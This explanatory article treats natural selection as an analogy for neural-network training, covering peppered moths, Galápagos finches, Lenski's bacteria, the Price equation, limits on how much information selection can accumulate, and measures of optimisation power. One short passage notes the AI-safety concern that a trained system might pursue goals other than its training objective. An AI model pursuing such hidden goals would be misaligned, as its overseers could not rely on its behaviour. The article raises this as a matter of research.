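# Natural selection and its use as an analogy for optimisation in AI

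## What are natural selection and neural-network training?

Natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population because heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave. Biologists use it to explain why living things fit their surroundings so well, such as why a hare runs fast or why an insect looks like the bark it sits on. Engineers produce most present-day artificial intelligence by neural-network training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical function until the function's outputs score well on some measure. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, often use natural selection to draw conclusions about training, because both build complicated things in small steps without a plan of the finished product.

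### Three conditions

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea of natural selection independently, and the Linnean Society of London heard their papers together on 1 July 1858. In *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties*, both men start from the fact that animals produce far more young than can survive. Darwin imagined eight pairs of birds, of which only four pairs rear young, with four young per pair each year. If none died, the original sixteen birds would become 2,048 in seven years. Bird populations do not grow like that, so most birds must die early or fail to breed. Individuals also differ slightly, and some of the differences affect survival. Darwin imagined a dog-like animal on an island where rabbits grow scarce and hares common. The lightest, longest-limbed and sharpest-sighted animals would survive the hungry season a little more often and rear more young,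 which would tend to inherit their build. After a thousand generations, he thought, the animal would have become a hunter of hares, much as breeders had improved the greyhound.

The greyhound is a product of artificial selection, which is the same process as natural selection except that a breeder decides which individuals reproduce. Darwin relied on the comparison because nobody doubted that breeders had changed cattle and sheep. Wallace distrusted it, arguing that poodles and pouter pigeons live only under human care, so we can't infer anything about wild animals from observations of tame ones. The two men who proposed the theory therefore disagreed from the start about how much we can learn about one selection process from another.

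A century later the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to its logical skeleton. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
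3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations (heritable fitness).

While all three hold, the population will change. Suppose a sooty wood holds 200 moths, half of them dark and half pale, and every moth's young share its colour. Birds find the pale moths more easily, so 60 of the dark moths and 40 of the pale ones live to breed. Each survivor leaves two young. The next generation has 120 dark moths and 80 pale ones, and if the survival rates stay the same, the generation after that is 69 per cent dark.

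Without variation, the population's colour does not change. If all 200 moths are pale, the birds eat 120 of them and the survivors' young are pale too. Heredity is also needed. If there are moths of both colours but a moth's colour depends on what it ate as a caterpillar, birds still eat more pale moths than dark, and 60 per cent of the survivors are dark. But their young are half pale and half dark, so the effect of the birds' hunting disappears every year. If colour is inherited but the moths live in a wood where both colours show up equally well, about 50 of each survive and the proportions stay roughly the same. In a 1985 restatement quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin said explicitly that all three conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

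The proportions stay only *roughly* where they were because chance also affects them. In a group of ten moths, five of each colour, a bird might happen to eat four pale ones and one dark one. The survivors would then be 80 per cent dark, even if the soot had given dark moths no advantage. Biologists call random changes in how common variants are genetic drift. It is strongest in small populations, because chance effects tend to cancel out in large ones. Wallace had already remarked that averages are unreliable when numbers are small and come closer to theory as the numbers grow.

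Lewontin's conditions are very general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance and do not require scarcity, so two strains of bacteria with excess food undergo natural selection if one divides faster. They also apply to molecules outside organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced new variants, some of which copied faster than the original under particular conditions. With a chemical that interferes with copying present, one resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the resistant variant had no advantage.

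### The peppered moth

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to offspring and that affects how the offspring develop. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Alleles are different versions of a gene. A trait is a feature of the organism, such as the colour of its wings.

The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, flies at night and rests on trees by day. It has a pale, speckled form and a dark form. Variation in a single gene, *cortex*, controls the difference, as *Genetic convergence of industrial melanism in three geometrid moths* reports. The dark allele is dominant, so one copy is enough to make a moth dark. The first official record of a dark moth comes from Manchester in 1848, according to *Industrial Melanism in the Peppered Moth Is Not Associated with Genetic Variation*. By the end of the century, dark moths made up more than 90 per cent of the population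 in the industrial towns of northern England, but they never became common in the rural west and south-west. Cook gives this history in *A Century and a Half of Peppered Moths* but cautions that few people counted moths during the early rise.

Then the air became cleaner and the pale form returned. In *Fifty per cent and all that*, Cook and Turner (2020) report the longest series of yearly counts, from a site on the Wirral, near Liverpool, where the dark share fell from 94.2 per cent in 1959 to 2.7 per cent in 2002. The moth has one generation a year, so the reversal took 43 generations. Cook and Turner also recount how the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane refuted the idea that pollution darkened the moths directly. He wrote in 1924 that breeders had produced lines of pale moths whose young were always pale, which would have been impossible if that idea were true.

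Variation and heredity were thus well established. The dispute was over whether the moths differed in survival and whether birds caused the difference. In the 1950s, Bernard Kettlewell had found that birds took more pale moths in polluted woods and more dark ones in clean woods. Critics objected that experimenters had placed moths at unnaturally high densities and on tree trunks, where wild moths supposedly seldom rest, and that some had pinned up dead moths. Michael Majerus designed a larger experiment to meet these objections but died in 2009 before publishing it. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his data in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012).

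Majerus first looked for wild moths while climbing the trees in his garden near Cambridge. Of the 135 he found, 52 per cent were on side branches and 35 per cent on trunks, so trunks were a normal resting place after all. For the experiment he put net sleeves around twelve randomly chosen branches each night and released one moth into each. Before dawn he removed the sleeves and noted where the moths had settled. Four hours after sunrise he checked which were missing. He used the two forms in about the same proportions as nearby moth traps had caught the year before. Over six years he released 4,864 moths.

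Across all years, 963 of 4,522 pale moths (21 per cent) and 100 of 342 dark ones (29 per cent) were eaten. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth was 91 per cent as likely as a pale one to survive a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 84 to 97. Moths live for several days, so this daily disadvantage is large enough to account for the fall in the dark share of wild moths near Cambridge, from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007.

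Majerus saw birds take only about a quarter of the moths that vanished, and he presumed that birds had eaten the rest because the species rarely flies by day. There were also few dark moths, which is why the interval is wide. An independent experiment makes both weaknesses less worrying. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, pinned 500 artificial moths with paper wings and pastry bodies to lichen-covered trunks in unpolluted woodland. After 48 hours, estimated survival was 64 per cent for the pale ones and 43 per cent for the dark ones. They also used a model of bird vision to compare museum specimens with tree bark, and found that pale wings were far closer to lichen in both colour and lightness. Neither experiment took place among soot, so the evidence for the Victorian rise of the dark form is still Kettlewell's work and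 the historical records. Drift explains neither the rise nor the later decline well. Dark forms of other moth species also increased in the nineteenth century, and dark peppered moths later declined in the Netherlands and the United States as well as in Britain, whereas random changes would not be expected to match across species and countries.

Fitness is the expected number of offspring, or gene copies, that a variant leaves, usually relative to the population average. In the imaginary wood of 200 moths, a dark moth had a 60 per cent chance of leaving two young, so its fitness was 1.2, against 0.8 for a pale one and an average of 1. Fitness depends on the surroundings, so in a clean wood pale moths are fitter than dark ones. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of its past bearers. Dark wings in Manchester were an adaptation to soot, and moths went on inheriting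 them after the soot had gone and the wings had become a handicap.

### Relatives and inclusive fitness

An animal can also pass on its genes by helping relatives, who carry many of the same ones. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for such help will spread. Hamilton's rule is

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a gene in the helper is also present in the recipient because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins 1/8.

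The essay *An Alien God*, by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a gene that makes its bearer sacrifice one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. If a unit is worth one offspring to either of them, *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring given up, so the gene spreads. For a cousin, *rb* is 0.375, so a gene for the same sacrifice would die out. Inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Helping the brother changes the bearer's inclusive fitness by −1 + 1.5, a net gain of half an offspring.

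### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that it multiplies and adds as it computes the output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of parameters. Training sets these automatically. It starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples.

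The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss. Suppose a network has a single parameter *w* and its output is *w* times the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at that point as −16, so the loss falls as *w* rises. The training program subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from *w*, which makes *w* 2.6, the output 5.2 and the loss 0.64. One more step brings the loss below 0.03. For a real network, the program computes the slope for every parameter at once, on a small batch of examples, and repeats the step many thousands of times.

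Engineers use reinforcement learning for tasks where they can score an action but have no list of right answers. For example, the network plays a game or writes software, and a program or a human judge gives the result a number, called the reward. Training then changes the parameters so that actions that earned more reward than usual become more probable and actions that earned less become less probable. The update rule uses the reward, but the network need not receive it as an input or have any representation of it.

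Engineers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 0.11 if it was 0.9. The pre-trained model is good at continuing text of any kind. Later training turns it into an assistant, partly by further gradient descent on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's preferences between answers or automatic checks of mathematics and code. The loss or reward used at each stage is called the training objective.

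### The process and the thing it shapes

Natural selection shaped the peppered moth, but it is separate from the moth and has no mind, as Yudkowsky emphasises in his essay. Fitness is a statistic about variants in a population. A moth's behaviour, such as settling on the underside of a branch at dawn, depends on its nerves and muscles, which need not represent fitness. Training is likewise separate from the network it produces. The loss is part of the engineers' program, while the finished network is a set of parameters that produces behaviour, including when nobody is computing a loss.

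AI-safety writers care about this distinction because a trained system might pursue something other than the objective used to train it. Their usual example is humans, who evolved through differences in reproduction but want many things besides offspring.

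## How much can selection change a trait, and how fast?

### How quickly a variant spreads

A one-line rule gives the speed at which selection changes a population. Let *p* be the fraction of the population that carries variant A, w_A the fitness of that variant, and w̄ the average fitness of everyone. In the next generation the fraction is

p′ = p · w_A / w̄

Suppose dark moths leave four surviving young each and pale moths three, and the two start out equally common. The average is 3.5, so after one generation the dark share rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 4 / 3.5, or 57 per cent. The average is then 3.57, and the next generation brings the dark share to 64 per cent. After seven generations it is 88 per cent. A quicker way to calculate this is to multiply the ratio of dark to pale moths by 4/3 each generation, which turns 1:1 into about 7.5:1 after seven generations.

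Most advantages are much smaller than that. If variant A is 1 per cent fitter than its rival, the ratio of A to its rival grows by only 1 per cent each generation. For A to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes 924 generations. About 240 of those generations pass before A reaches 10 per cent, and another 240 pass between 90 and 99 per cent. In a species with a generation time of 25 years, like ours, the whole change takes about 23,000 years.

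The rule can also be used to estimate the strength of selection from an observed change. When the dark share of the Wirral's peppered moths fell from 94.2 to 2.7 per cent in 43 generations, the ratio of dark to pale fell by a factor of nearly 600, which corresponds to a disadvantage of about 14 per cent per generation. The true figure was probably larger, because this calculation assumes that every moth has young of its own colour, whereas many dark moths carry a hidden pale allele that selection cannot act on.

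For animals with two copies of each gene, *p* is the frequency of an allele and w_A is the average fitness over all the animals that carry it. An allele that has an effect only when an animal has two copies therefore spreads extremely slowly while it is rare, because nearly every copy is paired with a dominant allele.

### The Price equation

Most traits, such as height or beak size, vary by degrees. In 1970 George Price found an equation for how the average of any trait changes. Frank (2025) derives it in a few lines in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*.

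Sort the population into types. Type *i* makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has trait value zᵢ and relative fitness wᵢ, scaled so that the average fitness is 1. After selection, its descendants make up a fraction qᵢwᵢ. They may differ from their parents, on average by Δzᵢ. The new average of the trait is therefore the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) over all types, while the old average was the sum of qᵢzᵢ. Subtracting the old from the new gives

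Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Because average fitness is 1, the sum on the left is the covariance of fitness and the trait, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The sum on the right is an average of the parent–offspring differences in which fitter parents count for more. So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of imperfect transmission from parent to offspring. The sooty wood of the previous section, with equal numbers of dark moths (fitness 1.2) and pale ones (0.8), illustrates both. If dark moths have the value 1 and pale moths 0, the average value is the share of moths that are dark. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the young have their parents' colour, the transmission term is zero and the dark share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If colour depends instead on what the caterpillar ate, and half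 the young of each colour of parent are dark, the average value falls by 0.5 from parent to young among dark moths and rises by 0.5 among pale ones. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1, which exactly cancels the effect of selection.

Frank stresses that the equation is only a notation for change and assumes nothing about what causes the change. It therefore holds for any population but predicts nothing until someone measures or assumes the covariance and the rule of inheritance.

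### The breeder's equation and the Galápagos finches

Animal breeders estimate how strongly a trait is inherited by plotting its value in offspring against the average of the two parents and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line is the heritability, h². If parents exceed the population average by 1 centimetre and their offspring exceed it by 0.4 centimetres, h² is 0.4. When parents and offspring resemble each other only because of their genes, the slope equals the share of the trait's variation due to the separate, additive effects of genes.

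The average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population before selection is the selection differential, S. In Price's notation this is Cov(w, z). The offspring of parents with value zᵢ average z̄ + h²(zᵢ − z̄), so they fall back toward the old mean by a fraction 1 − h² of their parents' lead. The transmission term is therefore −(1 − h²)S. Adding the covariance S leaves the response to selection, R:

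R = h²S

The derivation assumes that the line is straight and that the environment does not itself shift the trait between generations. It also fails if fitness depends on something else that parents pass on and that affects the trait.

Peter and Rosemary Grant compared the equation with what happened on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos where they and their colleagues had marked and measured most of the medium ground finches. In 1977 almost no rain fell. The birds ate the small, soft seeds first, and soon mainly large, hard ones remained, which only birds with deep beaks could crack. About 85 per cent of the finches disappeared. Peter Boag and Peter Grant reported in 1981 that average beak depth was 9.42 millimetres before the drought and 9.96 among the survivors, so S was 0.54 millimetres. Boag had compared young birds with their parents and estimated the heritability of beak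 depth at about 0.8. The equation therefore predicts a response of 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43 millimetres, or 4.6 per cent of the original depth. The next generation's beaks were about 4 per cent deeper.

The agreement is good, but it isn't a very precise test. Parents and young share a food supply as well as genes, some young have a different father from the one at the nest, and not every survivor bred. A heritability of 0.65 would have predicted 3.7 per cent, which fits about as well. Still, an inherited trait did change measurably in a single generation, because selection was severe and the variation was already there. Selection later reversed direction. Heavy rain in 1983 produced an abundance of small seeds, and small-beaked birds survived better in the years that followed.

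### Why most good mutations disappear

The finches did not have to wait for new mutations. A useful new mutation starts in one individual, which may die or fail to breed for unrelated reasons.

In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance that a new beneficial mutation establishes itself. Suppose each copy of the mutation leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, with an average of 1 + *s*, where *s* is the advantage, and that this number follows the Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of rare, independent events). If *s* is 1 per cent, the first copy has a 36 per cent chance of leaving none. Let π be the chance that the first copy's line survives indefinitely. The line dies out only if every copy in the next generation founds a line that dies out, so 1 − π = e^(−(1+*s*)π). For small *s*, π is close to 2*s*. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has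 about a 2 per cent chance of establishing itself, and on average it must arise about fifty times before one copy succeeds.

A mutation with no effect also has some chance of spreading to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. In a population of N individuals with one copy of the gene each, the chance is 1/N, because exactly one of the N copies will eventually be the ancestor of all the rest and each is equally likely to be that one. Selection matters when it shifts the odds noticeably away from 1/N. Motoo Kimura, a Japanese population geneticist, later found a formula for the chance of fixation that covers both cases, (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)), and it gives these values:

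| Population size | No advantage | Advantage of 0.01% | Advantage of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.01% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.023% | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

An advantage of 0.01 per cent makes almost no difference to a mutation's odds of spreading through a population of a hundred, because drift outweighs it. In a population of ten thousand it more than doubles those odds, and in a population of a million it multiplies them by 200. Selection starts to outweigh drift when the population size *N* times the advantage *s* is about 1. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, likewise find that selection's influence on which of two alleles prevails rises most steeply around that value. Large populations can therefore respond to fitness differences that are too small to have much effect in small ones, and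 they also produce more mutations in each generation.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest direct test of these ideas began in February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a flask with a little glucose. Every day the researchers move one hundredth of the liquid into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings. Every 75 days, or about 500 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants.

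Fitness in this experiment is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's when the two compete. After 2,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew about 37 per cent faster than the ancestor. The lead was around 50 per cent at 10,000 generations and around 70 per cent at 50,000. Progress slowed sharply, as expected if mutations with large benefits spread first. But it didn't stop, and a curve that keeps rising more and more slowly fits the data better than one that levels off at a maximum. The experiment has since passed 75,000 generations.

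The twelve populations gained fitness at similar rates, so chance seems to have had little effect on the overall trend, but it had a much larger effect on particular abilities. The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Around generation 31,500, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it, which none of the other eleven populations has done. A few hundred generations after the ability became efficient, that population's flask was visibly cloudier than the others.

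Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then thawed cells from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared only in lines that started from generation 20,000 or later. It took so long to evolve because it depended on earlier mutations. One simple mutation would not have taken that long, since nearly every single-letter change to the DNA must have occurred many times in each flask by generation 20,000. The decisive step was a duplication that placed a copy of a citrate-transport gene next to a DNA switch that is active when oxygen is present. Further mutations then made the weak new ability useful.

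How long such a step takes also depends on the conditions. In 2016 Scott Minnich's group at the University of Idaho obtained citrate-using *E. coli* in as few as 12 generations by keeping the bacteria for long periods where citrate was almost the only food. Lenski's bacteria got fresh glucose every morning, so a cell that used citrate weakly gained little from it. The delay of 31,500 generations therefore applies to Lenski's conditions and isn't a general measure of how hard the change is.

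### How much information can selection accumulate?

All these cases concern one trait or one mutation, but an organism has thousands of genes, and selection has to act on them through a limited number of births and deaths. Several biologists have tried to work out how much change that limit allows.

In 1957 Haldane counted the individuals who die or fail to breed because they lack a better allele while it replaces a worse one, and called the total the cost of natural selection. If the better allele has advantage *s* and frequency p, these individuals make up a fraction s(1 − p) of the population in each generation. Over the whole replacement, they total ln(1/p₀) times the population size, where p₀ is the allele's starting frequency. The total doesn't depend on *s*, because a weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations. For an allele that starts at one in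 ten thousand, the total is 9.2 times the population size. Haldane allowed for paired genes and recessive alleles and took 30 times the population size as a typical figure. If a species can spare a tenth of each generation, it can then replace one gene every 300 generations.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted Haldane's cost of selection into bits. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, or to halve the possibilities. Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the outcome would occur by chance, so taking an allele from frequency p₀ to fixation yields log₂(1/p₀) bits, and each unit of Haldane's cost corresponds to 1.44 bits. He put the cost a population can sustain at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits. He concluded that higher animals had gained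 something like 10⁸ bits, or about 12 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago.

Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by looking at bodies and behaviour instead of genes. He measures, in bits, how narrowly a species' traits are specified (Worden 2022, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*). A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species that is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed. If each couple has N offspring, of whom two survive on average, the information can grow in the long run by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, or one bit for four offspring and three for sixteen. Worden imagines a realistic case in which a new sense organ needs 40 bits, raises fitness by 20 per cent and evolves in ten steps of 4 bits. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation.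 He also uses the limit to argue that people share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, because the human brain has had only about two million years to diverge.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation and the fitter half survives. In random genomes, the number of good bits varies by about √G/2 around its mean, so removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.4√G. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is 4,000 good bits in one generation. The population can sustain this pace only if it reproduces sexually, because recombination, the shuffling of the parents' genes, keeps producing new combinations for selection to act on. Without sex, MacKay found a gain of about one bit per generation.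 Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, also found a large acceleration when they let simulated bacteria exchange alleles with their surroundings. Like MacKay, they assumed that every gene adds its own small amount to fitness.

Worden thinks it is absurd to assume that genes contribute additively to fitness. He argues that a protein either folds properly or doesn't, and that a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. The citrate example supports him, since the key mutation was of little use without the ones that came before it. But the finches' beak depth responded much as it would if many genes each added a little, which supports MacKay, and genetic surveys of large populations have since found that architecture to be common. Additive fitness is therefore a poor model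 for the origin of a new organ but a fairly good one for the adjustment of an existing organ. MacKay also objected that Worden let an individual's genes alone fix its chance of having children, when in nature that chance depends on the competition too. Worden replies that this makes little difference to his result, though he concedes that his derivation was never a rigorous proof.

The two men were also counting different things, since MacKay counts good bits in the genome and Worden measures how narrowly selection has specified the body. Hledík and colleagues supply a definition that covers genes and bodies alike. They compare the probabilities of all possible outcomes under selection with the probabilities under mutation and drift alone, and express the difference in bits. If selection dictates the DNA letter at *n* sites, that is 2n bits, because each site has four possible letters. If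 selection merely tilts the odds at a site, it contributes a fraction of a bit. They then prove that the information a population gains in one generation is at most

k · N · C

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and up to 2 for sexual ones. For Kimura and Worden the limit was roughly C itself, so the new limit is higher by a factor of about N.

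The table of fixation chances shows why the factor is so large. Drift alone will eventually make one variant or another universal. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of only 0.01 per cent more than doubles a mutation's chance of being that variant, with almost no extra deaths. Kimura and Worden treated evolution as deterministic, with selection alone spreading each allele. Hledík and colleagues show that this is inefficient, because much of the effect of strong selection is to make an allele spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. In the extreme case, where only carriers of the allele may breed and it takes over at once, the gain is one bit per unit of cost, as in the older theories.

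The definition of information from Hledík and colleagues also settles part of the argument between Worden and MacKay. A limit of one bit per generation fails in MacKay's model even under this definition, which is stricter than MacKay's. In his model with 10⁸ positions, the first generation of selection raises the chance of a good bit at each position from 0.5 to 0.50004. This adds 4,000 good bits, but only about half a bit of information under the stricter definition. A hundred such generations would raise the chance to about 0.504. Because this kind of information grows roughly with the square of the shift, the total would then be a few thousand bits, or tens of bits per generation on average.

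The maximum rate at which selection can add information to a genome is a poor guide to the usual rate. Hledík and colleagues calculate that, with an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, selection could in principle specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. That is some 600 million bits, or 600 bits per generation. They consider it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions can undo earlier gains, as they did on Daphne Major.

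### Yudkowsky's speed limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the older limits into discussions of artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), which claimed that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation. He also proposed a limit on the total information selection can maintain. Copying errors change each DNA letter about once in 10⁸ generations, and removing a harmful mutation from the population must take, on average, one death or one failure to breed. If selection can remove only about one such mutation per generation, it can protect no more than 10⁸ letters. At two bits a letter, the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

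Yudkowsky's own computer simulation did not support this, and he said so in an addendum. According to a summary of the debate on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, his mistake was to overlook that one death can remove many mutations, even if every mutation takes a death to remove. The individuals who lose the competition tend to be those who carry the most mutations. If the average individual carries *n* harmful mutations and mating is random, removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √n. The amount of DNA that selection can maintain is then proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, rather than to its inverse, as Yudkowsky had assumed. He acknowledged that such a rule, if generally true, would allow all three billion letters of the human genome to be meaningful.

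That calculation assumes that selection removes exactly the worst half every time, which no natural population achieves. But the 25-megabyte bound is also hard to reconcile with observation. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that selection constrains 8.2 per cent of the human genome, or about 250 million letters. That is two and a half times Yudkowsky's maximum, although not every letter in a constrained region necessarily matters.

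The one-bit speed limit isn't a general law either. It follows from Kimura's and Worden's assumptions, and it fails when many genes have small, additive effects and sex reshuffles them. Yudkowsky fell back on the observation that species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation, which may well be right. For a complex new structure whose parts work only together, Worden's estimate of a few hundredths of a bit per generation could be closer to the truth than any of the theoretical maxima. But counting births and deaths can't establish either claim, because both are about how evolution has usually gone and need evidence from fossils and genomes.

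## Does natural selection optimise anything?

### Optimisation without a mind

Foxes have jaws suited to catching rabbits, and rabbits have legs suited to escaping foxes. Yudkowsky points out in *An Alien God* that a single designer would hardly have made both, since no engineer gives a toaster one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away. Natural selection explains the conflict, because genes for better jaws spread among foxes and genes for faster legs spread among rabbits, with nothing coordinating the two. Yudkowsky still considers the results of this mindless process much closer to a designer's work than to the products of pure chance.

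Natural selection can produce only some kinds of apparent purpose. Yudkowsky quotes the biologist George Williams, who remarked that many people think rattlesnakes have rattles for our benefit. Genes for rattles must have spread because snakes with rattles left more young, perhaps because large animals avoided stepping on them. Natural selection also cannot prepare for later improvements. In the human eye, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and pass back through the retina, which leaves a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas the right way round. No single mutation could both turn ours around and reroute the nerves, and an animal with only half of the change would be blind.

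An optimisation process reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some measure, whether or not a mind is involved. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to calculate how powerful such a process is. He divides the number of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred by the total number of possible outcomes. The smaller this fraction, the harder it would be to do as well by chance. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction.

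Suppose ten sites in an animal's DNA can each hold one of two letters, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and we rank these by how well the animal survives. If the population ends up with the best combination, only 1 of the 1,024 is at least as good, so the optimisation power is 10 bits. If it ends up with the second-best, 2 of the 1,024 are at least as good, which gives 9 bits. A result that barely makes the top half scores 1 bit, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20.

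The calculation doesn't account for effort, so one commenter objected that the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best one. Yudkowsky answers by dividing the score by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid on that basis, because human engineers need far less time and material than an ecosystem does. Another commenter, replying to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), showed that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence that there was none, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

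Simple counting also treats all outcomes as equally likely in the absence of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such measures, instead assumes a default distribution of what would happen if nobody acted. For natural selection, the obvious default is the distribution under mutation and drift alone, which Hledík and colleagues used as the baseline for defining genetic information.

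The hardest part is choosing the ranking. The economist Robin Hanson objected that we can explain any behaviour as optimising some set of preferences. Yudkowsky replied that a ranking is justified only if it helps us predict what will happen. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by supposing that it is optimising for heads, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description that predicts just as much. Fitness is the natural choice of ranking for evolution, but biologists have disagreed for most of a century about whether selection maximises it and whose fitness is involved.

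### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a species' fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness because of their genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seemed to imply that the average fitness of a population never falls. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Other geneticists found his derivation obscure and produced models in which average fitness fell, and many concluded that the theorem holds only in special cases.

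George Price, whose equation for the change in a trait appeared in the previous section, resolved the puzzle. Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, showed that Fisher was referring to only one part of the change in average fitness. Let *Q* be the frequency of an allele and *b* its average effect on fitness, estimated by fitting a straight line to the fitness of individuals with different numbers of copies. The average fitness *M* is then the sum of *bQ* over all alleles. If primes mark the values a moment later, the total change is

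M′ − M = Σ b(Q′ − Q) + Σ (b′ − b)Q′

In the left-hand sum, the allele frequencies change while the alleles' effects stay fixed. Fisher attributed this part to natural selection, and his theorem is that its rate equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the variance due to the separate effects of alleles. In the right-hand sum, the effects change. Fisher attributed this part to the environment, in which he included climate, crowding, other species and even the ways genes alter each other's effects.

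In the sooty wood, where half the moths are dark (fitness 1.2) and half are pale (0.8), the average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. In the next generation 60 per cent of the moths are dark, so if nothing else changes, average fitness rises to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. The increase equals the variance, as the theorem requires. (With separate generations, the increase is the variance divided by the average fitness, which here is 1.) But if the wood can feed only 200 moths, the extra young starve and average fitness falls back to 1. Selection contributed +0.04 and the environment −0.04, so the moths are better camouflaged but leave no more young than before.

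Fisher understood that something like this must usually happen, because a species whose average fitness stayed well above replacement would overrun the earth, and one whose average fitness stayed well below it would die out. Price concluded that natural selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. What counts as fit changes with the conditions, so these improvements need not add up to progress on any fixed scale. Price judged the theorem correct but less important than Fisher had thought, and complained of its "shifting standard of 'fitness'".

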